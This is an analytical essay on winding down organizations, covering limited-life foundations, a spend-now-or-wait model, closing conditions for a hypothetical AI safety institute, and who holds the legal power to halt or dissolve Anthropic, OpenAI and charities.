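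Atlantic's trustees worried early on that employees would leave before it closed. Proscio interviewed nearly 20 employees, and only three talked about leaving in the next year or two, none because of the closure. Some were motivated by the prospect of finishing something. But these interviews took place at least six years before the last grants, when the end still seemed remote. One employee had asked every year when the job would end and had never received an answer. Colin McCrea, a senior manager, pointed out that staff outside the United States rarely left, because there were few other foundations to hire them.

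Other foundations paid people to stay. At AVI CHAI, a foundation for Jewish education, employees who stayed until the last day could draw their pensions immediately, while those who left earlier had to wait until 65. None of the eligible staff had left when Loh and Buteau did their interviews, though the foundation's North American director worried that the benefit also kept people from taking better jobs. The Andrea and Charles Bronfman Philanthropies promised at least a year's notice and gave two long-serving employees two years' pay. A safety-focused AI institute would probably find it harder to keep staff, because many of its researchers could move to a frontier AI company within weeks.

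**Grantees.** Several leaders in Loh and Buteau's study thought their first duty was to do no harm to the groups they were leaving. Some foundations funded fewer groups in their last years to make those groups strong enough to survive, which meant dropping others sooner. Lankelly Chase set aside £2.3 million in one year for organizations that depended critically on its money or had precarious finances.

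Even a modest share of a budget can be hard to replace. The Fund for Global Human Rights gets about 10% of its annual budget from Wellspring, a large human-rights funder that is winding down. The Fund said in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Even in an Era of Trust-Based Philanthropy, Grantees Can't Trust Funders* that Wellspring had promised an ethical exit but that grantees were still wondering how to fill the gap. A year earlier, the field's largest funder, Open Society Foundations, had announced an overhaul and planned to lay off 40% of its staff. One funder's careful planning can only help grantees so much if other funders withdraw at the same time.

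Closing foundations tend to give money with fewer conditions. In Ostrower's survey, 46% often paid for grantees' general running costs, compared with 36% of permanent foundations. Vivyan, in *Spending more, giving more flexibly and shifting power*, found the same tendency at two small British trusts, Gower Street and the Sir Ernest Cassel Educational Trust, where she and her co-author worked.

The studies contain more examples of closing foundations that spent too slowly at first than of ones that spent carelessly on weak projects in their last months, which is the usual fear. Slow early spending can, however, cause a rush later. The Fund for Democratic Communities, in North Carolina, gave its investment managers a ten-year spending plan around 2010 and then spent less than planned every year for four years. Its leaders said they needed time to develop ideas and build relationships before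 they could spend that much effectively. Lankelly Chase now has the same problem on a much larger scale.

Atlantic nearly had the opposite problem. It planned to spend about $400 million a year for a decade and then taper off. In 2006 an internal team warned that this might leave too little for large final grants to groups that needed to outlive the foundation. After Oechsli took over in 2011, Atlantic ended or reduced existing programs to free money for such grants, and made staff justify each one from scratch. The Long-Term Future Fund's old managers have a far easier task because they have at most $2.8 million left to give.

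Market losses can disrupt any of these plans. After the crash of 2008, AVI CHAI moved its closing date from 2026 to 2019 rather than cut its annual spending. The Bronfman foundation lost more than 20% of its assets, and its founder had to add money. Foundations have less time to recover from losses as they near closing, so most move into safer investments and accept lower returns. Lankelly Chase sold its shares and bought mostly highly rated bonds shortly before markets fell in April 2025.

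Running costs don't fall in line with grants when a foundation closes. Lankelly Chase's staff, governance and office costs were £2.4 million in the year to March 2024 and £2.5 million in the next, while its grants and other program spending halved. These costs therefore rose from 15% of its charitable spending to 28%. Purkis noted that the budget included £250,000 for advisers, facilitation, consultation and managing the change. Atlantic needed up to four years after its last grants to finish its remaining business. For a smaller organization, a slow closure can use up much of the money it was meant to release.

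**Knowledge.** Most leaders in Loh and Buteau's study wanted to preserve what their foundations had learned, but they had no common method and no clear place to start. Atlantic did more than most, giving its archives to Cornell University and commissioning a series of books on its work. Even so, one employee told Proscio that a new colleague needed a year or more to get fully up to speed, which suggests that existing staff knew a lot that nobody had written down.

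Foundations that plan to close by a certain date don't always do so. Gower Street planned to close in 2030 but put it off after a larger foundation gave it about £11 million to spend by 2031 (Civil Society, *Grantmaker to continue operating after £11m funding boost*, 2026). Local Trust, an English funder of neighborhood projects, has kept to its limit. The National Lottery Community Fund gave it £217 million in 2012 on condition that it spend the money within 15 years, and it is now closing (Civil Society, *Local Trust to close after funding agreement ends*, 2026). A donor's deadline may be harder to put off than one a foundation sets itself, but two cases aren't enough to establish that.

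### Whether to spend early or wait

One argument for closing is that money can do more good if it is spent sooner. An Atlantic employee explained to Proscio that a good project's benefits grow over time, and if they grow faster than an investment would, spending the money now does more good than saving it. The argument is stronger if the money might also arrive too late, as it easily could in AI safety.

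Suppose money earns 5% a year, and every year there is a 10% chance that events make it useless, perhaps because a catastrophe has happened or because governments have already settled the rules it was meant to influence. A dollar kept for a year grows to $1.05 but has only a 90% chance of still mattering. Compared with a dollar spent now, its expected usefulness is

1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945

Waiting a year therefore loses 5.5%, and the loss compounds. If the hypothetical AI institute saved its $12 million for ten years, it would have about $19.5 million in the bank, but the expected usefulness of that money would equal only $6.8 million spent today. The result depends heavily on the chance of being too late:

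| Yearly chance that money comes too late | Expected usefulness of $1 after ten years |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.63 |
| 2% | $1.33 |
| 5% | $0.98 |
| 10% | $0.57 |
| 20% | $0.17 |

Waiting is better below a break-even point of about 4.8% a year. If the benefits of early spending grow by 3% a year, as the Atlantic employee's theory suggests they might, the break-even point falls to about 1.9%.

There is a serious case for staying open. Purkis points out that many great campaigns, such as those for the abolition of slavery and for women's rights, took decades, and that a closed foundation cannot help people who need it later. Donors may also learn over time which work is useful. This could matter a lot in AI safety, because people have long argued over whether some of the best-known research did more good than harm. Even at Atlantic, one trustee admitted that nobody had ever shown with evidence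 that a big grant today is worth more than five smaller ones later.

Higher returns also favor waiting. With a 15% annual return, a dollar's expected usefulness would grow 3.5% a year despite the 10% risk, and some donors who own shares in AI companies may expect such returns. But those shares would probably rise fastest if AI advanced quickly, which is also when the money would be most likely to come too late. Multiplying an average return by an average risk therefore makes waiting look better than it is. If rising share prices bring many new donors into AI safety, money will be easier to find later, which is another reason to spend early.

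The sum also leaves out the shortage of good projects that slowed the Fund for Democratic Communities. Suppose the institute had $12 million to give in grants, but could find good uses for only $4.5 million a year, and each dollar beyond that did half as much good. Spending everything at once would be worth $8.25 million spent on good projects. Spending it in three equal parts, a year apart, would be worth about $11.4 million, even with a 10% yearly chance of being too late. So the directors should spend quickly on good projects and hold the rest for later. On these figures, they should fund a project now if each dollar would do at least 94.5% as much good as a dollar spent on the best project they expect to find next year. If the yearly risk were 20%, the threshold would be 84%.

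## Setting the conditions for closing in advance

A board that decides to keep its organization open can still agree on what would make it close later. A closing condition is an event, measurement or date, fixed in advance, at which an organization must close or justify continuing. The simplest kind is an end date, which limited-life foundations use, but a date doesn't depend on whether the organization is doing harm.

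### Why decide early

The best time to write a closing condition is when the organization is founded, before anyone has much to lose from closing. By the time harm appears, the people who must act have salaries, reputations and perhaps shares at stake. Founders also don't know what evidence will turn up, so they can't pick a standard that their own work will pass.

A written condition also narrows the later argument. Without one, a director who thinks the hypothetical institute should close has to persuade colleagues both that the evidence is unfavorable and that closing is the right response. If the board has already agreed on the response, its members only have to argue about the evidence.

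The main objection to setting closing conditions in advance is that founders know the least about how the work will turn out. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and safeguarding its models, is an example. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) said it would need stricter safeguards for any model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. According to the list of changes in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided a year later that this ability didn't call for those safeguards and should prompt further testing instead. If the ability had been a closing condition, the company might have closed over something it soon considered minor. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the rule because it had learned something or because it wanted an easier one.

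People can also game a condition. If the institute had to close once three developers were training models on its tests, its staff could stop asking developers what they trained on.

Both objections are strongest against a condition that automatically closes an organization when a measure reaches a set number. A condition that forces a review is safer, because reviewers can dismiss a false alarm and notice when staff have stopped asking questions. But a review takes more resources, and its quality depends on how good the reviewers are.

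### The parts of a closing condition

A complete condition for closing specifies what to measure, what result is bad enough to close, who judges it, by when, and what happens if nobody acts. "We will close if we do more harm than good" covers only the first two, and only loosely. It doesn't require anyone to judge the harm by any date, and if nobody does, the organization stays open.

The default matters because it determines what happens when the directors don't reach a decision. Suppose the institute's six directors split three to three. The institute stays open if the rule is "continue unless stopped" and closes if the rule is "close unless renewed". The same is true if a meeting is postponed or a report is missing. Directors who want to stay open gain from every delay under the first rule, while the second requires them to produce evidence and win a vote. However, the second rule could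 also close a useful organization because of a quarrel or a missed deadline.

### Texas agencies that expire

Texas has applied "close unless renewed" to state agencies since 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025) explains that state law ends an agency on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. Before that date, the commission's staff evaluate the agency and recommend changes. The commission's five senators, five representatives and two members of the public then hear testimony and send their proposals to the legislature. An agency that is not renewed gets a year to wind down, according to doc.surf's *Sunset Advisory Commission*.

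The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, and another 54 whose work it transferred or consolidated. That is about one outright abolition for every 14 reviews, though the share of agencies abolished is higher, since the same agency can be reviewed several times. Abolition has become rarer, perhaps because the early reviews removed the agencies that were easiest to do without. An older Commission count, published with savings estimates that run to 2013, listed 37 outright abolitions, so there have been only about five since.

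Reform is much more common than closure. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations have become law. A safety-focused AI organization that adopted a similar rule should probably expect most reviews to change its work without closing it.

Texas also shows how a legislature can get around its own deadline. Of the 12 bodies in the latest round, nine were not subject to abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). For another body, the Higher Education Coordinating Board, a bill in the legislature moved the expiry year from 2025 to 2029. There can be good reasons to do this, such as spreading out the commission's workload, but the people who set a deadline can usually move it.

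### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would continue to exist while assisting the other project.

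Unlike most such promises, this one has a number and a time limit. But "might be" makes the number only an example, and OpenAI set no test for "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious" and named no outside judge. Suppose Anthropic announced that it would probably build AGI within 18 months. OpenAI's executives could reply that the real chance was 40%, that OpenAI would get there sooner, or that Anthropic was not safety-conscious enough. They would have some support for the last reply. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In practice, OpenAI would step aside only if its own leaders came to think well of a competitor that was about to beat them.

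The Charter containing this promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans, lists the promise among those that survived the 2025 restructuring. But OpenAI left it out of the new principles it published in April 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. OpenAI wrote the Charter and could presumably rewrite it. Attorneys general oversee the nonprofit's control of the business, but they seem very unlikely to order OpenAI to help a rival because of a promise worded this loosely.

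### Anthropic's promises to stop

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes what the company would do if safety proved unattainable. In a "pessimistic scenario", where nobody can control AI much more capable than people, Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. If things were slightly better, the response "could" involve collective work on safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". Anthropic wrote that in the pessimistic case "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", but it didn't say that it would close or stop selling the models it had.

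In the essay's most demanding sentence, Anthropic said it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This resembles the Texas rule because the company bears the burden of justifying its continuation. But Anthropic didn't define sufficient evidence, name a judge or set a date. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, argues that the company's leaders have instead expressed strong optimism that they can control AI. Amodei's recent promise to stop if Anthropic ever lost its belief in safe AI is weaker, because it puts the burden of proof on the doubters. Outsiders cannot enforce either statement, and Anthropic could drop both whenever it liked.

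The Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained a much firmer commitment. In 2023 Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety rules for their level. The "and/or" allowed the company to keep training a model and only delay its release, although elsewhere in the policy it promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the security around it. The promise made no exception for competition, and a footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

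Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Both the policy and Anthropic's public log (2026) describe the changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a broader argument that a model is far from dangerous; moved regular testing from every three months to every six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs; dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
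| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring one level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause whatever rivals do |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Reworded the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; made clear that the company may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
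| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold again; guaranteed unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this central promise. In 2026 the company explained that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now recommends strict standards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

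This is a serious argument, and Anthropic had said from the start that it would update the policy. But competition was already foreseeable in 2023, when the company refused to let rivals' conduct excuse its own. One participant in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had definitely not described the earlier policy as depending on other companies. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The second view goes too far, since Anthropic did build safeguards to meet the policy's requirements. But the company changed the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

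Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. A single competitor that is close behind and cannot make that argument would therefore release Anthropic from both obligations.

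Anthropic reached the research threshold in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this announcement on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but they show how much a threshold can depend on whether the judge looks at one model or at the company's overall progress. Anthropic's rivals were so close behind that it could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor was near.

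The training delay that Anthropic announced later that month was therefore voluntary, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's precautions are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's share filing that its founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees can report violations and outside reviewers can publish criticism, but the power to remove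 the rule belongs largely to people who would lose money and influence if it stopped the company.

### A condition for the institute

The hypothetical institute could do better with a short clause in its founding documents:

> On July 1, 2029, and every two years after that, the institute will begin winding down unless an outside panel has found that its work over the previous two years left the danger from AI lower than it would have been without that work. At least four of the panel's six members must make this finding in a signed report published by April 1 of that year. A missing or late report counts as a decision to close.

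The clause sets a minimum. Even after a favorable vote, the directors would remain free to close the institute because its people and money could do more good elsewhere.

Four of six is a two-thirds vote, but it is also the smallest possible majority, so its most important effect is that a tie closes the institute. To estimate how often this rule would close a good institute, suppose each panelist has an 80% chance of judging the institute correctly and their mistakes are independent. The third rule in the table adds a second panel of different people, who vote only if the first panel declines to renew.

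| Rule | Useful institute closes at one review | Useful institute closes within five reviews | Harmful institute survives one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unless four vote to close | 1.7% | 8% | 9.9% |
| Close unless four vote to renew | 9.9% | 41% | 1.7% |
| Close unless four members of either panel vote to renew | 1.0% | 5% | 3.4% |

A 41% chance of wrongly closing within ten years is too high for most boards, and good researchers might not join an institute with those odds. Adding a second panel removes most of this risk. It also leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than "continue unless stopped", though at up to twice the cost. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real panelists read the same papers and share the same blind spots. The institute should suspend any disputed work until the second panel votes.

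The most obvious risk to the clause is a captured panel. AI safety is a small field, and directors who chose the panelists could easily find four friends, especially with two panels to try. The institute could instead let a funder, a university and a critical outside group each choose two members of each panel. Panelists could serve a single term and receive their fee before the vote. The institute could also borrow the rules Anthropic applies to its outside reviewers, which bar financial interests in the company and family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. It should also exclude rivals' staff, because a rival that wanted the institute closed would need only three members on each panel.

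A vague measure could make even an honest panel's vote meaningless, because if six members are asked whether an institute's effect is positive, each may answer a different question. The panel should use the earlier test for continuing or closing, and each member should publish the figures they put into it. The institute could fix in advance what evidence it must hand over, such as every case in which a developer held back a model after a bad test result, every developer known to train on its tests, and where departing staff went. If it withholds evidence, the panel should vote as though that evidence were unfavorable. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset Review Questions* include how successful an agency has been in achieving its mission, which is a sensible place to start. The clause should not turn any of this into a target score, because staff would work toward the score.

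The board could also amend the rule, as Anthropic did and the Texas bill proposed. To keep directors who expect to lose a vote from canceling it, the clause could require an outsider's consent to any amendment and delay the amendment until after the next review. Conditional funding is probably a better safeguard. If a funder paid the institute in two-year installments and released each one only after a favorable vote, an institute whose directors ignored the panel would soon run out of money. This works less well if the institute already has $12 million in the bank, which is another reason to agree on the condition early.

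### Companies that would shut down later

Some people think a safety-minded AI company should shut down under certain circumstances, but not now. Dickens asked them what those circumstances are, how anyone would recognize them, and why outsiders should believe the company would follow through.

The company could commit to stop building more capable models if independent experts do not find a strong argument that its best model is safe. This condition is reasonable, since Anthropic already recommends that developers make such arguments to third parties. But a company may sincerely believe that continuing without that argument is safer than leaving the field to careless competitors. In that case, it should say that it has no condition for stopping alone, because a condition that lapses whenever a competitor is careless is nearly the same as having none.

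Outsiders would need access to the company's internal data to know whether the condition had been met, and the freedom to publish what they found. This is feasible. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research examined Anthropic's data, interviewed its staff and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the nonprofit had no power to make the company act on the findings.

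Outsiders have little reason to expect a company to follow its own closing rule if it judges its own compliance and can rewrite the rule. Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build its successor, while Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. A company can evidently support a stricter rule for everyone than it will adopt alone, so a law would be more believable than a promise. Anthropic faces a smaller test in January 2027, when it must decide whether its progress on safety and security is good enough to end the training delay. If it publishes the standard beforehand and lets an outside evaluator judge the result, its promises to stop later will be easier to believe.

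## Who can decide to dissolve, and when courts and attorneys general step in

A closing condition has no effect unless someone with legal authority acts on it. A charity's board of directors usually has that authority, while a company's board normally needs the shareholders to agree as well. State officials and judges can stop a closure and, much more rarely, force one.

### What a charity's directors may and must do

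In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit and many other American organizations are incorporated, a charity with no voting members can dissolve if a majority of the directors in office vote for it. The hypothetical institute has six directors, so four would have to agree. If a charity has members who elect the directors, those members must also approve the dissolution. New York's rules are stricter. Two-thirds of the members voting must agree, and a charity that still has assets needs the consent of the attorney general or a court.

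The directors must use this power for the charity's purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter about OpenAI from legal experts, nonprofits and former employees, quotes the court's warning that any action posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond a charity's legal powers.

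Keeping the organization alive is not one of those goals. If the institute exists to reduce the dangers of AI and its directors conclude that it increases them, voting to continue for the sake of the staff would put the institution ahead of its purpose. The duty to protect assets doesn't require the institute to continue either, because its money can go to another charity. Toner was therefore probably legally correct in the remark attributed to her in November 2023, that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Investors had some warning. *Not for Private Gain* quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement that all investors and employees sign agreements putting its Charter first, even if they lose their entire stake.

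The court in *Oberly* also held that judges cannot second-guess a charity's facially valid decisions any more than they can second-guess the business judgment of company directors. This protects directors who close an organization because they honestly believe it does harm, as well as those who look at the same evidence and honestly decide to keep it open.

### Votes and duties in a public benefit corporation

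Delaware's default rule for dissolving a corporation also applies to public benefit corporations. A majority of the whole board must resolve that the company should dissolve, and then holders of a majority of all voting shares must approve. Unvoted shares therefore count against the proposal.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion than directors of a charity. They must weigh profit, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people the company materially affects, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. If a charity's directors conclude that their work defeats the mission, they must put the mission first. Directors of a public benefit corporation who reach the same conclusion may do so too, but they may also decide that the shareholders' losses matter more.

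Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The hypothetical institute could spend a sixth of its money on $2 million of Anthropic stock (about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83) and sue the company for neglecting the public. It would probably lose, because Delaware law protects a balancing decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Even if the institute won, dissolution would be unlikely, since a judge could instead order the directors to weigh the interests again.

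*Not for Private Gain* objected that the people who can sue have strong financial reasons to want more profit and less public benefit. That is true of most shareholders, though a few who care about safety could sue to protect the public benefit.

### Who could dissolve Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust share control of the company. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes most of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic goes public*, Vonk (2026) counts four board seats for the trust and three for the founders.

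Under the default rule, the trust's four directors could propose dissolution on their own, but the founders could defeat it in the shareholder vote. The founders could approve a dissolution, but their three directors needed at least one of the trust's directors to propose one. Ordinary shareholders could neither propose nor approve a dissolution.

The founders must vote the special share as a group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares. Four founders are therefore enough to approve a dissolution. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both founders and directors, so as few as six people could dissolve Anthropic: the Amodeis, two other directors and two other founders.

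Before Anthropic went public, Gioino reported that some decisions needed a supermajority of its board. If that rule still applies and covers dissolution, the trust's four directors would need the vote of at least one of the founders' directors just to propose it.

Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give 80% of that away. By voting to close, even a founder who cared nothing for personal wealth would give up about $16 billion in future donations. If the founders disagreed and the decision passed to ordinary shareholders, it is hard to imagine those shareholders voting to end a company that press estimates value at about $1.5 trillion, since they would receive only what was left after creditors were paid.

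The trust could more easily bring about a halt, because a board can stop training new models by ordinary resolution, without asking shareholders. The trustees could not order this themselves, since Anthropic's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with people who agreed.

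As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees could then respond by overruling the trust. Investors held a similar power before the company went public. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes one threshold in the earlier charter as 85% of the voting power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required majority was meant to grow over time because the company would need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

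Gioino reports that Fried considers the investors' power to end the trust the arrangement's main strength. Trustees who know that others can remove them will push the company in a certain direction but won't go too far. That may make the business stable, but it also leaves the trustees least able to act alone when they want something drastic. The present trustees may never want anything drastic. They include a former head of the Federal Reserve, the chief executive of a global health charity, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety.

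The founders' special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the trust could still propose a dissolution, because its power to choose most of the board has no end date, but ordinary shareholders would decide whether to approve it. Anthropic is therefore easier to dissolve now, while a few founders can deliver the shareholder vote, than it will be after they leave.

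### Who could dissolve OpenAI

OpenAI's business and the nonprofit that controls it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, are separate legal entities, and either could dissolve without the other. The Foundation appoints every director of the business, so it could choose directors who would propose closing it, but the shareholders would still have to approve. If votes follow ownership, the Foundation has 26% and would need about another 24%. Microsoft's 27% would be enough. Without Microsoft, the Foundation would need just over half of the remaining shares.

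As at Anthropic, the people in charge of OpenAI could stop dangerous work more easily than they could dissolve the company. Under the October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. On those matters, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Their duty is then closer to a charity director's than to the usual balancing of interests in a public benefit corporation.

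The people who hold these powers are unlikely to use them to shut OpenAI down. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the board of the business. Gioino reports that Fried thinks the directors are as free to act against investors as the 2023 board was, but that Altman selected the current board and it probably won't do anything "crazy". Fried is concerned about their successors, because an arrangement like this has to work for decades.

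The Foundation could also dissolve itself. If it has no voting members, a majority of its directors could decide to do so, although the attorneys general would have a say in what happened to its assets. The business would carry on without its largest charitable shareholder. It would also lose the body that can overrule investors, unless another charity took over the right to appoint the business's directors. People who want OpenAI to stop building AI should therefore be careful about asking for its nonprofit to be dissolved.

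### Closures and sales that others challenged

A court can stop a charity from closing even when its board has the votes to close it. In February 1979 the trustees of Wilson College, a women's college in Pennsylvania with falling enrollment, announced that it would close that summer. Students, alumnae and others sued. In *Zehner v. Alexander* a county judge ordered the college to stay open and removed two of its trustees. State law forbids the directors of a charity to divert its property from its purpose without a court's permission, which Wilson's trustees had not sought before announcing the closure. The judge also wasn't convinced that running the college had become impracticable. Wilson survived and later admitted men.

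Pennsylvania's courts now give nonprofits more freedom in other respects. In 2016 the state's highest court held that a nonprofit may take any action that neither the law nor its articles prohibit, unless the action is clearly unrelated to its stated purpose. But the rule on diverting property remains, so a board there should still go to court before it commits itself.

In 1999 the directors of Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital asked a New York court to let them close the hospital, sell its buildings for about $41 million and spend the money on clinics in poorer parts of the city. The attorney general objected. The judge found that the directors had shown neither of the things New York law required: that the terms were fair and reasonable to the hospital, and that the sale would promote its purposes.

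The judge was especially troubled by the order in which the directors had made their decisions. Attracted by the value of the land, they had settled on selling it before they seriously considered whether the hospital should change its mission. They had also paid too little attention to other ways of keeping the hospital going. He wrote of a "duty of obedience", meaning that directors must be faithful to the purposes of the particular charity they run. Clinics might have done more good than a specialist hospital, but that wasn't enough to justify changing the mission.

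Sweet Briar College, a women's college in rural Virginia, announced in March 2015 that it would close in August because of financial problems it could not overcome. It still had an endowment of tens of millions of dollars, much of it in restricted gifts. The county attorney, Ellen Bowyer, sued on the state's behalf. She argued that the college held its property in trust under the will of its founder, Indiana Fletcher Williams, who had left her plantation for a school in memory of her daughter.

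The trial judge refused to stop the closure, partly because he thought trust law could not apply to a corporation. On June 9 the Virginia Supreme Court ruled that this was a mistake, since a corporation can be a trustee. It sent the case back without deciding whether Sweet Briar was one, or whether closing would break the terms of the will. Less than two weeks later the attorney general announced a settlement. Alumnae pledged $12 million, the state agreed to lift restrictions on $16 million of the endowment, and a new president and a mostly new board took over. The college stayed open, though no court had ruled that the old board was wrong to close it.

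In *Whose Public?*, Brody (2004) warns against reading too much into such cases. Most charity disputes settle quietly, and courts publish so few decisions that any one of them may not represent settled law. Colleges and hospitals also have alumnae, patients and neighbors who will fight for them. An AI research institute has fewer defenders, although its staff and grantees might object.

All three boards would have been in a stronger position if they had explored and documented the alternatives before announcing a decision. If a board closes an institute because of harm, its minutes should show that it first estimated the harm, then considered a pause, a merger and a change of work, and only then discussed who might receive the money. Directors who hope to work for the recipient should not vote. If state law requires a court's approval, the board should get it before telling funders that the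 matter is settled.

The challengers in Virginia and Pennsylvania wanted to show that the colleges could survive. That argument would be irrelevant against a board closing its institute because of harm, since the board could admit that the institute had enough money for years. Opponents would have to argue that the board was wrong about the harm or that a remedy other than closing would end it.

### Attempts to force a charity to dissolve

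South Williamsport, a Pennsylvania borough, once had three volunteer fire companies. Two merged into a new department, but Independent Fire Company No. 1 stayed out. In 2016 the borough recognized only the merged department, which left Independent unable to fight fires in the borough, the only purpose named in its articles.

The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *In re: Independent Fire Co. No. 1* (2020), an unreported opinion, describes what happened next. At the borough's prompting, the attorney general's office asked a court to dissolve Independent. The office had little evidence to support dissolution and dropped that claim. It accepted that Independent could continue to exist, but wanted all of its property to go to the merged department. Independent had more than $700,000 and still had members, held meetings, paid its bills and took part in charitable activities. It had also asked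 neighboring townships whether it could fight fires for them.

The trial judge agreed that Independent's stated purpose had become impracticable, but he refused to order what he called an "asset grab" and ruled that the company could fight fires for other places nearby. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania also let Independent keep its money, but for a different reason. Under state law a charity holds gifts in trust, but not everything it owns, and the attorney general's office had not identified which of Independent's assets were gifts. To take the rest, the state would have needed a court order dissolving the company, and it no longer wanted one.

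The opinion lists four grounds on which Pennsylvania courts may dissolve a nonprofit corporation involuntarily:

- Its objects have wholly failed, it has abandoned them, or achieving them is impracticable.
- Those in control have acted illegally, oppressively or fraudulently, and dissolution would benefit the members.
- The corporation is misapplying or wasting its assets, and dissolution would benefit the members.
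- The directors are deadlocked, the members cannot break the deadlock, and it threatens irreparable injury.

The first ground looks most useful against an organization that defeats its own mission. However, the court suggested that "impracticable" is harder to prove for dissolution than for redirecting a gift, and it repeated an earlier warning that forcing a solvent corporation to dissolve is "a drastic measure" for extreme circumstances. Although Independent could no longer fight fires in the only place its articles named, the judges saw signs that it had not completely failed, because it might still respond to other emergencies or amend its articles.

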